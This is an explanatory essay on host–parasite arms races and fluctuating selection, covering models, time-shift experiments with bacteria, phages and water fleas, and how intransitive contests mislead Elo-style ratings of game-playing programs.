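The race changes if resistance or infectivity has drawbacks. A resistant host may grow more slowly when no parasites are around, and an infective parasite may produce fewer offspring. *Tracking costs of virulence in natural populations of the wheat pathogen* explains that such drawbacks can stop fully resistant hosts or fully infective parasites from taking over.

Suppose, in Song and colleagues' formulas, that infection by an ordinary parasite lowers the host's fitness by 0.5 and raises the parasite's by 0.5. Infectivity reduces both effects by a fifth, to 0.4, and resistance reduces the host's remaining fitness by a tenth.

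| | Ordinary parasite | Infective parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible host | Host loses 0.50, parasite gains 0.50 | Host loses 0.40, parasite gains 0.40 |
| Resistant host | Host loses 0.10, parasite gains 0 | Host loses 0.46, parasite gains 0.40 |

When all hosts are susceptible and all parasites are ordinary, a resistant host loses 0.10 instead of 0.50, so resistance spreads. Infective parasites then spread too, because they gain 0.40 from each resistant host while ordinary parasites gain nothing. Once infective parasites are common, resistance becomes a disadvantage, since a resistant host loses 0.46 and a susceptible one 0.40. As susceptible hosts return, ordinary parasites gain 0.50 from each of them while infective ones gain 0.40, and the populations move back towards their starting point.

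In Song and colleagues' model with constant population sizes, the shares of the types circle round a balance point. With these numbers, 20 per cent of hosts are resistant at that point and 87 per cent of parasites are infective. The share of resistant hosts there depends only on how much infectivity reduces a parasite's gain. If infectivity reduced that gain by 40 per cent instead of 20, the share would be 40 per cent. If resistance harms a host more than an infection does, both resistance and infectivity disappear and the race ends.

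Fenton and Brockhurst (2007), in *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution*, simulated hosts and parasites with five such genes each. When the genes reduced fitness only slightly, hosts accumulated resistance genes and parasites accumulated infectivity genes, then both lost them in a crash and began again. When infectivity genes reduced fitness a lot, the populations could settle into a stable state with no infective parasites and one or two resistance genes in every host. Cycles occurred over a wider range of fitness costs if each additional infectivity gene reduced the parasite's fitness more than the last. Making the same change to the host's resistance genes had little effect.

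Gene-for-gene models need fitness costs to cycle, whereas matching-alleles models do not. Buckingham and Ashby add that a gene-for-gene system can cycle at two speeds. Hosts with the same number of resistance genes, but different ones, can replace each other quickly because rare types have an advantage, while costs drive a slower rise and fall in the average number of resistance genes.

It is less clear how well these models describe nature. Researchers have argued over whether plants and their pathogens fit the gene-for-gene or the matching-alleles pattern. Both patterns exist, and some researchers regard them as ends of a spectrum, with most real systems in between. The evidence on costs is weaker. Biologists have measured costs of resistance in many hosts, but according to *Tracking costs of virulence*, they still know little about the corresponding costs to parasites. Experiments often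 establish that a trade-off exists without revealing its shape, which helped determine whether the populations cycled or came to rest in Fenton and Brockhurst's simulations.

### Three modes of Red Queen coevolution

Brockhurst and colleagues generalize from these models to three modes, which differ in the traits that decide a contest:

| | Fluctuating | Escalatory | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic basis | A few genes of large effect | Many genes, or a trait that varies continuously | Many genes, or a trait that varies continuously |
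| What decides the contest | How closely the traits match | The difference between the traits on a single scale | How closely the traits match, in several dimensions |
| Selection | Back and forth | In one direction along the scale | Away from the enemy for victims, towards the victim for enemies |
| Genetic change | Types rise and fall in turn | New variants sweep through the population | New variants sweep through the population |
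| Example | Water snails and parasitic worms | Poisonous newts and garter snakes | Lodgepole pines and crossbills |

Matching alleles produce the fluctuating mode. In the escalatory mode, a newt benefits from being more poisonous than its predators can tolerate, and a snake benefits from tolerating more poison than the newts contain. This mode corresponds to arms race dynamics, and it is the only one in which we can measure both sides on one scale and say that both have increased. The increase need not last, because escalation can reverse where extreme traits reduce fitness too much. Brockhurst and colleagues say that this downward phase is less well documented.

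In the chase mode, a victim can escape in many directions. Suppose pines evolve thicker cones, crossbills evolve bills that can open them, and the pines then evolve longer cones. Each change in the cones helps the trees against the crossbills living at the time. But a bird that never specialized in thick cones may have no trouble with long ones, so the trees have changed without becoming harder to feed on in general.

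A contest can also combine escalation and fluctuation. Wild flax and its rust fungus seem to escalate when researchers compare populations across a large area, but to fluctuate within single populations over short periods. Brockhurst and colleagues also doubt that competition, which was central to Van Valen's hypothesis, often sustains such cycles. Competing species tend to diverge, which weakens the conflict between them, whereas a parasite depends on its host.

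Steady adaptation can leave both sides no better off even without repeating types. Scott and Queller (2019), in *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model*, modelled a single trait z that both sides influence, such as the probability of infection. Each side i has its own optimum oᵢ, and its fitness falls with distance from it:

wᵢ = e^(−ω(oᵢ − z)²)

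The constant ω sets how steeply each side's fitness falls as the trait moves away from that side's optimum. In one setting, both sides have a fitness of 0.8 when the trait lies halfway between the two optima. If the parasites shifted the trait to their own optimum, the hosts' fitness would drop to 0.41.

In the simulations, each side kept acquiring helpful mutations, but the other side's adaptations cancelled the gains. Far more mutations spread than in a population that adapted alone. Fitness was lower than in a population whose environment changed by the same amounts in random directions, because an opponent's adaptations are usually harmful, while random changes sometimes help. One side could gain an advantage through stronger selection or through larger or more frequent mutations, but with diminishing returns.

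### Chance and the end of the cycles

The equations for matching alleles assume infinite populations, so a type can become extremely rare and still recover. In a finite population, a rare type can vanish through genetic drift, the random change in the shares of types from one generation to the next. If a type is expected to supply 2 per cent of the next generation, and each of 100 newborns is drawn at random, the probability that none belongs to it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With 10,000 newborns, the probability is practically zero.

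Selection can keep hosts and parasites level, but if one side loses a type by chance, the cycle ends and the other side gains a lasting advantage. If type 1 hosts die out, type 2 parasites take over and nearly every contact leads to infection. If type 1 parasites die out, type 1 hosts spread and infections become rare.

Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013), in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, simulated coevolution with changing population sizes. Infections kill hosts and multiply parasites, so both populations boom and crash. When the researchers held the sizes constant, the average time until one type took over grew exponentially with population size. When they let the sizes vary, that time was much shorter and barely depended on the average size, because each crash could reduce a type to a few individuals. They concluded that new mutations repeatedly sweeping through populations,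 rather than endless oscillation, drive host-parasite coevolution.

Schenk and colleagues agree that changing population sizes speed up the loss of types, but their results are more favourable to cycles. Competition within a species pulls the types back towards balance. This makes the cycles die out in infinite populations, but protects them in fairly large finite ones by counteracting the random changes that can eliminate a type. Without mutation or immigration, a type always disappears eventually. When they allowed five types to mutate into one another, extinct types reappeared, and oscillations alternated with sweeps by single types.

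The rare-type advantage also preserves less diversity than it seems to. MacPherson, Keeling and Otto (2021), in *Coevolution fails to maintain genetic variation in a host–parasite model*, compared matching-alleles coevolution in a finite population with drift alone and found that coevolution did not preserve the variation. Chance seems to matter in nature too. *Strong Bottlenecks Constrain Adaptive Coevolution in a Host–Parasite Metapopulation* attributes shared patterns of genetic diversity in a water flea and its parasite mainly to random changes as local populations die out and a few founders replace them.

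### An argument for sex

Cycling became important in biology partly because it might explain why sex exists. Typically, half of a sexual female's offspring are sons, who bear no young, so an asexual line made up entirely of daughters grows twice as fast, other things being equal. Engelstadter (2015) credits the Red Queen explanation for sex to John Jaenike in 1978 and William Hamilton in 1980. Parasites adapt to the unchanging genotype of a common asexual line, while some of the varied offspring of sexual parents escape them. The argument requires only that common genotypes keep becoming worse, not that any genotype is better than the rest. Support for the argument is mixed. *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency* reports that beetles reshuffled their genes more after coevolving with a parasite, but does not treat this as unequivocal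 evidence. Buckingham and Ashby note that in theory parasites can maintain sex even without cycles.

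## Testing hosts against parasites from the past and the future

To find out whether a parasite has changed, biologists need to test it on an unchanged host. After the myxoma virus had spread among wild rabbits, researchers infected rabbits of a single laboratory line with virus strains from different years and compared how many died. They also tested wild rabbits from different years against standard strains of the virus. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) cites this work as a way to follow both sides of a coevolving pair. However, relying on a single reference host or strain can mislead, as the uneven panel of parasites did in the matching-alleles example.

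### Crossing every date with every other

A time-shift experiment instead uses opponents from many dates. Biologists freeze samples of both species at regular intervals, or dig up dormant eggs and spores, and later revive them. They expose hosts from each date to parasites from each date and count the infections. The counts form a payoff matrix like the invented ones for players A and B, with contemporaries on the diagonal. The method works best for hosts that breed quickly and can reproduce clonally, according to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015).

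As in the invented matrices, the diagonal entries may hardly change. Koskella and Parr (2015) explain in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* that holding one side at a fixed date shows what the other side gained before any response could cancel it.

In an arms race, where abilities accumulate, hosts should easily resist parasites from the past and do badly against parasites from the future. This difference should grow with the time separating host and parasite. Under fluctuating selection, parasites do best on hosts from the recent past, because they have just adapted to them. They do worse on older hosts, which had a different mix of types.

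The table compares the two patterns for parasites of generation 15. The arms race figures are invented. The cycle figures come from the twenty-generation matching-alleles example, in which the infection rate between any two samples follows from their shares of type 1.

| Hosts from generation | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race: contacts that lead to infection (%) | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
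| Cycle: contacts that lead to infection (%) | 46 | 50 | 57 | 50 | 40 |

The two rows are almost the same from generation 10 to generation 20. Only the results for older hosts show that the parasites in the second row have been cycling. Gandon and colleagues found the same ambiguity in simulations, where both processes produce a steady rise in infection from past parasites to future ones over short time shifts.

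Genetic variation can also help distinguish arms races from cycles. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, a study of a single-celled host and its parasite, explains that arms races leave little variation because each new variant replaces the previous one, while cycles preserve old variants side by side. It still describes time-shift experiments as the most direct way to tell the two apart.

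### Bacteria and viruses in the laboratory

Most time-shift experiments use bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called bacteriophages or phages. Both evolve within days and survive freezing. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, early laboratory contests, mostly between *Escherichia coli* and one of several phages, ended after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles. In one cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then overcome it. Each contest ended with a type of bacterium that the phage could not infect. Bacteria can often escape by altering or losing the surface molecule that a phage attaches to, which is usually easier than it is for the phage to adapt to a new one.

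In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported continuing coevolution between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2. They grew the two together, regularly moved a small part of each culture to fresh medium, and crossed samples from different dates. Phages from two transfers earlier, or about 14 bacterial generations, infected fewer bacteria than contemporary phages, and phages from two transfers later infected more. The pattern also held over much longer shifts, which is why Gandon and colleagues classify it as an arms race. Both sides kept their abilities against opponents they had met earlier, so they made historical progress.

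The arms race slowed when the same bacterium and phage evolved together for longer. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined infection tests with sequences of the phage gene for the tail fibre, which affects what a phage can infect. Fluctuating selection was present throughout and became more important as the arms race slowed. Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025), in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, report that the experiment lasted sixty rounds of transfer, or roughly 400 bacterial generations.

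Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the increasing disadvantage of being a generalist. Suppose that each of six phage types kills 10 per cent of the bacteria that cannot resist it. A bacterium's first resistance slows its growth by 2 per cent, the second by a further 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. The first three resistances help the bacterium more than they slow its growth, but the fourth does not. From then on, a bacterium can gain only by replacing resistance to a phage type that has become rare with resistance to one that has become common. Bacteria therefore continue to have three resistances, but the phage types they resist keep changing.

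The evidence counts against the rival explanation that the organisms ran out of useful mutations. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, a review, reports that resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values in these runs, although some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage and phages that infected every bacterium. These generalists did not take over, as we would expect if their broad resistance or infectivity reduced their fitness in other ways.

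Cost is probably not the only limit on an arms race. Buckingham and Ashby also cite physiological limits, and Jdeed and colleagues mention limited resources and a restricted number of possible mutations. The switch from an arms race to fluctuating selection does not have to be permanent. According to Jdeed and colleagues, fluctuating selection can divide a population into groups of phages and bacteria that interact mostly within their own group, where a new arms race can begin.

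### Parasites revived from pond mud

Ellen Decaestecker and her colleagues looked for the same processes outside the laboratory. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* and the bacteria that infect them both leave dormant stages in pond mud, where deeper layers are older. In a 2007 study covering about 30 years of coevolution, the researchers revived both from several layers and exposed the water fleas to parasites from their own time, the past and the future. Parasites infected hosts from their own time better than hosts from earlier or later layers.

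An arms race cannot easily explain this result, because parasites should then do better on old hosts than on contemporary ones. Fluctuating selection can, but only under certain conditions. Gandon and colleagues model the share of type 1 in each species as a regular wave. If T is the length of a cycle, L is the time by which the parasites lag behind the hosts, and Aₕ and Aₚ are the sizes of the two waves, then parasites sampled a time D after the hosts have an average infection rate of:

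W(D) = ½ + AₕAₚ cos(2π(D − L)/T)

The rate is highest when D equals L, so parasites always do best on hosts from one lag earlier. A study that samples only a few dates can miss this peak. If the cycle takes eight years, the lag is one year and both waves have a size of 0.3, parasites infect 59 per cent of hosts from one year earlier and 56 per cent of contemporary hosts. Researchers whose layers of mud are four years apart would miss the hosts from one year earlier. They would find 56 per cent for contemporary hosts and 44 per cent for hosts from four years before or after, so parasites would seem to do best on contemporary hosts.

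For contemporary hosts to rank highest in this way, the lag must be less than a quarter of a cycle, and the interval between samples must be longer than 2L and shorter than T − 2L. Gandon and colleagues infer that the pond parasites follow their hosts closely. This would happen if selection were stronger on the parasites, or if they had shorter generations or more genetic variation. The same advantage should let parasites infect hosts from their own pond better than hosts from elsewhere. An earlier experiment with this kind of water flea and parasite found no such effect, but its populations were far apart, and the theory may not apply at such distances.

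Gandon and colleagues see a similar pattern in a person with chronic hepatitis C. Blood plasma taken in 1990 neutralized neither the virus from 1977, the year the illness began, nor the virus from 1990. Plasma taken in 1991 neutralized the 1990 virus but still not the one from 1977. The immune system was reacting to the virus of the recent past, although one patient is very little evidence.

### One summer in the leaves of horse chestnut trees

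Britt Koskella ran time-shift experiments on wild bacteria and phages from trees in Britain. Horse chestnut leaves contain both, and Penczykowski and colleagues report that the bacteria's average susceptibility to phages peaked at 35 per cent in July. In an earlier study that Koskella and Parr describe, phages from September infected bacteria from the recent past better than contemporary bacteria. They were less successful against bacteria from four months earlier, as expected under fluctuating selection. This peak in infectivity on bacteria from the recent past appeared only when the bacteria came from the phages' own tree.

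Koskella and Parr then reversed the test, measuring how well bacteria resisted phages from other dates. They collected leaves from eight trees in an Oxfordshire park on four dates between June and September 2011. They grew 768 colonies of bacteria from the September leaves, 96 from each tree, and tested them all against 32 phage samples, one for each combination of tree and date. They put drops of each phage sample on a layer of bacteria and looked for clear spots where the bacteria had not grown.

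September bacteria resisted phages from earlier months better than phages from September. Their resistance did not depend on how much earlier the phages came from, or on whether they came from the same tree. A scarcity of phages early in the season could also have explained the low infection rates, so Koskella and Parr tested July phages on bacteria from July and from September. The September bacteria were more resistant than the July bacteria.

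The two studies therefore found different patterns, although they involve the same trees and period. The phage pattern looks like fluctuating selection with local adaptation, while the bacteria seem to have gained general resistance. Koskella and Parr suggest that phages and bacteria may be following different dynamics.

This is a stronger test of progress than most time-shift experiments because it includes phages from other trees. Those phages come from partly separate arms races, so resistance to them is some evidence of global as well as historical progress. The evidence is limited because the trees stood within 450 metres of each other and phages may have travelled between them.

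Another problem is that the 768 colonies belonged to a community of several kinds of bacteria, and Koskella and Parr did not know how its composition changed over the season. If a naturally resistant species became more common between July and September, average resistance would rise even if no species had evolved.

### Richer surroundings and more company

The same two species can have an arms race in one environment and fluctuating selection in another. *P. fluorescens* and its phage have an arms race in laboratory medium but showed fluctuating selection in soil. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* suggests as a reason that resistance and infectivity reduce fitness more where nutrients are scarce. Consistent with this, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* that extra nutrients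 shifted the balance away from fluctuating selection. *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* compared undisturbed soil, soil mixed daily and soil shaken continually in water. Mixing raised the numbers of both bacteria and phages and favoured an arms race.

How a phage enters the cell also affects the type of coevolution. Jdeed and colleagues describe experiments with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and six phages, some of which attach to pili, the hair-like structures the bacterium uses to move. Bacteria with fewer pili are harder to infect but less mobile. These phages produced fluctuating selection, whereas phages that attach to molecules of the outer membrane produced arms races.

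Adding a second phage can stop bacteria from becoming more resistant. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, grew *P. fluorescens* for 12 days with one of two closely related phages, or with both. They tested bacteria from days 4, 8 and 12 against phages from each of those days. Bacteria that faced a single phage became steadily more resistant, and in one of these treatments the estimated chance that a colony was susceptible fell from 3.2 per cent on day 4 to 0.05 per cent on day 12. Phages improved in every treatment, and their estimated chance of infecting a colony rose from 0.05 to 1.5 per cent over the same period.

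When both phages were present, the bacteria quickly became resistant and then stopped improving, while the phages continued to improve. The phages therefore infected a growing share of the bacteria living at the same time. The bacteria most likely stopped improving because no single mutation made them resistant to both phages. In a separate test, colonies that had evolved resistance to the second phage remained susceptible to the first, and only about half of the colonies resistant to the first also resisted the second. The bacteria needed a more general defence, but either they could not evolve one or it would have reduced their fitness too much.

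Many host–parasite pairs may never begin an arms race. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs*, Castledine, Padfield and colleagues (2025) grew three soil bacteria for eight weeks, each with a phage that infects only that species. Some cultures contained a single pair, and others contained all three. The table shows the percentage of bacterial colonies resistant to the original phage after two weeks.

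| Bacterium | Alone with its phage | All three pairs together |
|---|---|---|
| *Ochrobactrum* | 54 | 0 |
| *Pseudomonas* | 7 | 0 |
| *Variovorax* | 100 | 90 |

Only the difference for *Ochrobactrum* was clearly larger than expected by chance. The phages of the other two species died out within two to four weeks. *Variovorax* had become almost completely resistant to its phage. Few *Pseudomonas* bacteria had evolved resistance, and their phage probably disappeared because it infected them poorly from the start. Only *Ochrobactrum* coevolved with its phage, and only when the two were alone. Even then, the phage slowly became more infective, while the bacteria's resistance fell in week four and only returned to its earlier level by week six.

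The researchers also checked whether resistance slowed growth among competitors and found no measurable cost in *Ochrobactrum* or *Variovorax*. They think competition reduced the bacteria's numbers, so the bacteria met fewer phages and produced fewer mutations. This suggests that cost does not explain every failure to escalate, though it could still explain Hall's long runs, which involved a different species and the later stages of a race. Biologists tend to study pairs they already know will coevolve, which may make coevolution seem more common than it is.

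Fluctuating selection can appear in a short experiment. In *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen*, Ford, Williams and colleagues (2016) let two bacteria, one that causes disease and one that protects against it, evolve together inside nematode worms for ten passages from one group of worms to the next. They took both bacteria from passage 7, paired each with its opponent from passages 4 to 10, and found fluctuating selection, even though the worms did not evolve.

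### A frozen ancestor and a constant flask

Biologist Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* is a useful comparison because it has no coevolving parasite. In 1988 he started twelve populations from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers transfer one hundredth of each culture to fresh medium with a little glucose. They freeze a sample every 500 generations, and the experiment has now run for more than 70,000 generations.

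To measure progress, the researchers thaw the ancestor, mix it with evolved bacteria and let the two compete for a day in the usual medium. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth:

w = ln(E₁/E₀) / ln(A₁/A₀)

E₀ and E₁ are the numbers of evolved bacteria at the start and end of the day, and A₀ and A₁ are the same counts for the ancestor. If the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold and the ancestor 50-fold, w is ln 150/ln 50, or about 1.28.

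The ancestor and the medium stay the same, so relative fitness (w) can rise only if the evolved bacteria have become better at growing in that medium. It had reached about 1.7 after 50,000 generations. Lenski and two colleagues reported in 2013 that a curve that rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit fit the data better than one that levels off.

In the phage experiments, by contrast, resistance stopped rising after a few hundred generations. A mutation that helps *E. coli* use glucose today will still help after 10,000 generations, because the medium will be the same. But the value of phage resistance depends on which phages are around, and if the phages it protects against become rare, the bacteria lose fitness by keeping a defence they no longer need. Selection in the constant flask therefore tends to preserve gains that improve performance against the ancestor, while selection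 in a coevolving pair may remove them.

Lenski's bacteria have improved only at living in that flask. All twelve populations lost the ability to grow on another sugar, ribose, within the first 2,000 generations. Their surroundings are also not perfectly constant, because each bacterium lives among the others. In one population, two lineages have coexisted for thousands of generations because each has an advantage when it is rare.

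One frozen ancestor would also be a poor judge of a cycling pair, because scores against it would rise and fall with the cycle.

### What short or coarse series can hide

Many time-shift experiments include only three or four dates. The mixing experiment sampled soil on days 4, 9 and 14, and the horse chestnut leaf samples span about three months. A directional trend over such a short period may be part of an arms race or one side of a slow cycle. In the long runs with *P. fluorescens*, a real arms race faded after the point when an experiment would normally have ended. A short experiment can rule out an arms race if the pattern reverses, but it cannot show that an arms race will continue.

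Sampling at long intervals creates the opposite problem. In the invented pond with an eight-year cycle, layers eight years apart would contain the same mix of hosts and the same mix of parasites. Every cross would give 56 per cent, and the pond would seem not to be evolving.

Each layer of mud may also contain several years of organisms, and pooling them makes the cycle look smaller. In Gandon and colleagues' model, pooling over a time G multiplies the swings by (sin(πG/T)/(πG/T))². If each layer in the example covered four years, the difference between 56 and 44 per cent would shrink to about 53 versus 47, and a study would need many more infections to detect it. If each layer covered a full eight years, the difference would disappear.

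Small samples are another weakness, especially for detecting fluctuating selection. Both of Castledine's experiments tested 12 colonies from each population at each date. If 5 per cent of the bacteria belong to a rare type, the chance that a sample of 12 misses it is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent. Fluctuating selection tends to favour rare types next, so a type that was present all along may later appear to have just evolved.

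In what Jdeed and colleagues call leapfrog dynamics, the winners become more resistant or more infective over time, as in an arms race, but they descend from rare lineages that split off early rather than from the previous winners. A time-shift experiment would detect an arms race, while genetic data would show one lineage replacing another and suggest fluctuating selection.

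## Why beating each predecessor need not add up to improvement

When each champion in a line beats the one before it, we can conclude that the line is improving only if the contests are transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Contests are intransitive if, for some three players, C beats A instead. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, but games of skill can also be intransitive, and a line of champions in such a game can get steadily worse even though each one beats its predecessor.

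### Four champions and three victories

Suppose each player has a skill and a type, which is rock, paper or scissors. A player's margin is its skill minus its opponent's, plus 3 if its type beats the opponent's type, or minus 3 if its type loses. If both players have the same type, only skill counts.

The first champion, (10, rock), has skill 10 and plays rock. A challenger with skill 9 that plays paper is one point less skilled but gains 3 points from its type, so it wins by 2. In the same way, (8, scissors) beats (9, paper) and (7, rock) beats (8, scissors), each by 2. But when (7, rock) meets (10, rock), neither gains points from its type, so (7, rock) loses by 3.

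The payoff matrix shows the margin of the player in each row against the player in each column:

| | (10, rock) | (9, paper) | (8, scissors) | (7, rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, rock) | 0 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| (9, paper) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| (8, scissors) | −5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (7, rock) | −3 | −5 | 2 | 0 |

The three victories over predecessors lie just below the diagonal. The last champion beats its immediate predecessor but loses heavily to the other two.

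The line can continue with (6, paper), (5, scissors) and so on. After ten steps, skill has fallen from 10 to 0, even though every newcomer has beaten its predecessor by 2.

The race need not decline in this way. A challenger at (11, paper) would beat (10, rock) by 4, and a procedure that always chose the largest margin would pick it over (9, paper). The decline becomes likely when the procedure accepts any winner, because weak challengers are usually easier to find than strong ones.

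### Ratings and what they leave over

In this payoff matrix, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so A_ij = −A_ji. Mathematicians call such a matrix antisymmetric. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use a result called the Hodge decomposition to split any antisymmetric matrix into two parts:

A_ij = r_i − r_j + C_ij

The rating r_i is the average of row i, including the zero for a player against itself. The difference r_i − r_j is the transitive part, since it puts all players on one scale. C_ij is the cyclic remainder. It sums to zero in every row, so a player's total gains from C_ij against some opponents equal its total losses against others.

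The rating of (10, rock) is its row average, (0 − 2 + 5 + 3)/4 = 1.5. The other ratings are 1.25 for (9, paper), −1.25 for (8, scissors) and −1.5 for (7, rock). The table compares the rating differences with the actual margins.

| Contest, from the first player's side | Actual margin | Rating difference | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, paper) against (10, rock) | 2 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| (8, scissors) against (9, paper) | 2 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
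| (7, rock) against (8, scissors) | 2 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| (8, scissors) against (10, rock) | −5 | −2.75 | −2.25 |
| (7, rock) against (9, paper) | −5 | −2.75 | −2.25 |
| (7, rock) against (10, rock) | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The ratings predict the wrong winner in all three contests that took place during the race, and the right winner in the three that didn't. We can also measure how much of the matrix each part explains, because the sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the actual margins. That total is 71 in this example, of which the ratings account for 30.5 and the cyclic part for 40.5, so the cyclic part is larger.

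The ratings also differ from the skills. The second champion is one point less skilled than the first, but its rating is only 0.25 lower because two of its three opponents are rocks, which paper beats.

### Why Elo hides the cycles

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised to rate chess players, gives each player one number. The predicted probability that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

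p_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400))

In the Elo rating system, the winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. Balduzzi and colleagues apply the decomposition to win rates by converting each probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the matrix antisymmetric. They show that a player's Elo rating is essentially the average of its row of log odds, so it leaves out the cyclic remainder. Rock, paper and scissors therefore all receive the same rating, and Elo predicts that each wins half its games against the others, although paper always beats rock.

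The same failure occurs between real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues examined results from seven versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle: an AlphaGo version with a network that judges positions, another with a network that suggests moves, and Zen. The table gives the first player's chance of winning in per cent. The last column comes from an extended version of Elo, which adds two numbers per player to approximate the remainder.

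| Contest | Actual | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-judging AlphaGo against move-suggesting AlphaGo | 70 | 41 | 72 |
| Move-suggesting AlphaGo against Zen | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| Zen against position-judging AlphaGo | 60 | 42 | 55 |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three contests, and the extended version gets all three right. However, the extended version has about 24 adjustable parameters to fit the 28 pairings among eight programs, so a close fit is not surprising.

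With intransitive players, Elo ratings also depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that if no set of ratings reproduces the true win rates exactly, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings, and playing more games does not remove the difference. The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of matches connects any two players, as in a race where each champion meets only its predecessor and its successor.

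We can apply this to the four champions, using margins instead of log odds. If each champion plays only its neighbours in the line, ratings that rise 2 points at each step fit the results perfectly.

| Player | Rating if everyone plays everyone | Rating if only neighbours play |
|---|---|---|
| (10, rock) | 1.5 | −3 |
| (9, paper) | 1.25 | −1 |
| (8, scissors) | −1.25 | 1 |
| (7, rock) | −1.5 | 3 |

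The second schedule reverses the ranking. A steadily rising rating in an arms race is therefore weak evidence of improvement if the players have played only their near contemporaries.

Elo can misrank players even when there are no cycles. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55 per cent of games each, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95 per cent. The game is transitive and player 1 is the best. But if each pair plays 100 games, player 1 wins 110 in total and player 2 wins 140, so Elo rates player 2 higher. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives this kind of example and proposes two scores per player, one for strength and one for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The example also means that a large remainder in the decomposition does not prove that a game contains cycles, since it may only show that the log odds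 are not additive.

### Number games

It is hard to tell why coevolution fails in a complicated game, because nobody knows how good the players are. In 2001 the computer scientists Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack avoided this problem with "number games", in which the players are numbers and, in the simplest version, the larger number wins. An observer can see whether the numbers are rising, but selection depends only on the results of their contests.

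To produce cycling, Watson and Pollack gave each player several numbers and compared any two players only on the number in which they were closest. The player (7, 3) beats (6, 6), because the first numbers are closer and 7 is more than 6. The player (2, 4) then beats (7, 3), because the second numbers are closer and 4 is more than 3. Although each new player beats the one before it, (2, 4) is lower than (6, 6) in both numbers and loses to it.

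A population can over-specialise when its opponents test only one ability at a time. Suppose that one population poses problems and the other solves them, and that each problem and each solver is a pair of numbers. A solver passes if its number in the same position as the problem's larger number exceeds that number. If every problem has its larger number first, as in (9, 2), only the solvers' first number matters. Over many generations the solvers may go from (9, 5) to (20, 0), because nothing preserves the second number. They can now pass (19, 2), which was far beyond their ancestors, but they fail the easy problem (1, 3), which their ancestors would have passed.

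In *Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon describe the same failure in evolved programs, where a trivial newcomer that poses a completely different problem displaces a highly refined solution. They report that Watson and Pollack call this "focusing on the wrong thing". They also describe opportunism, a related failure in which a simple solution displaces a sophisticated one by exploiting a single weakness.

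The number games prove that the rules of a contest alone can cause these failures, even when the players and the algorithm are very simple, but they cannot show how often real games have such rules.

### Are real games most cyclic at middling skill?

Most games that people play have both a transitive and a cyclic part, and *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) calls them hybrid games. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) claims more specifically that a game's strategies resemble a spinning top when plotted with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to lose to everybody and few ways to play nearly perfectly, and it is wide in the middle, where many styles of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

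The first piece of evidence is a proof that such games contain enormous cycles. Players can use their moves to send signals before the result of a game is settled. Each strategy in the proof first encodes its identity in its moves, then identifies its opponent in the same way. Both then follow a prearranged table of winners, and the designated loser loses on purpose. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle through all the strategies. In noughts and crosses, this works for any table of 47 strategies, and Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

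Nobody trying to win would play these weak strategies, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that ordinary players encounter them. It also does not show how cycling changes with skill.

For that, the researchers sampled about 1,000 players per game, built from search programs that differed in how far ahead they looked and in their random choices. They included programs that tried to lose, and had every player play every other. To measure cycling, they first found a Nash equilibrium of the results, which here is a mixture of strategies that no single strategy beats on average. The strategies in that mixture form the first cluster. They then removed that cluster and repeated the procedure on the rest. In a fully transitive game every cluster has one member, while rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three. Among our four champions, the first three form one cluster and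 (7, rock) is alone in the second.

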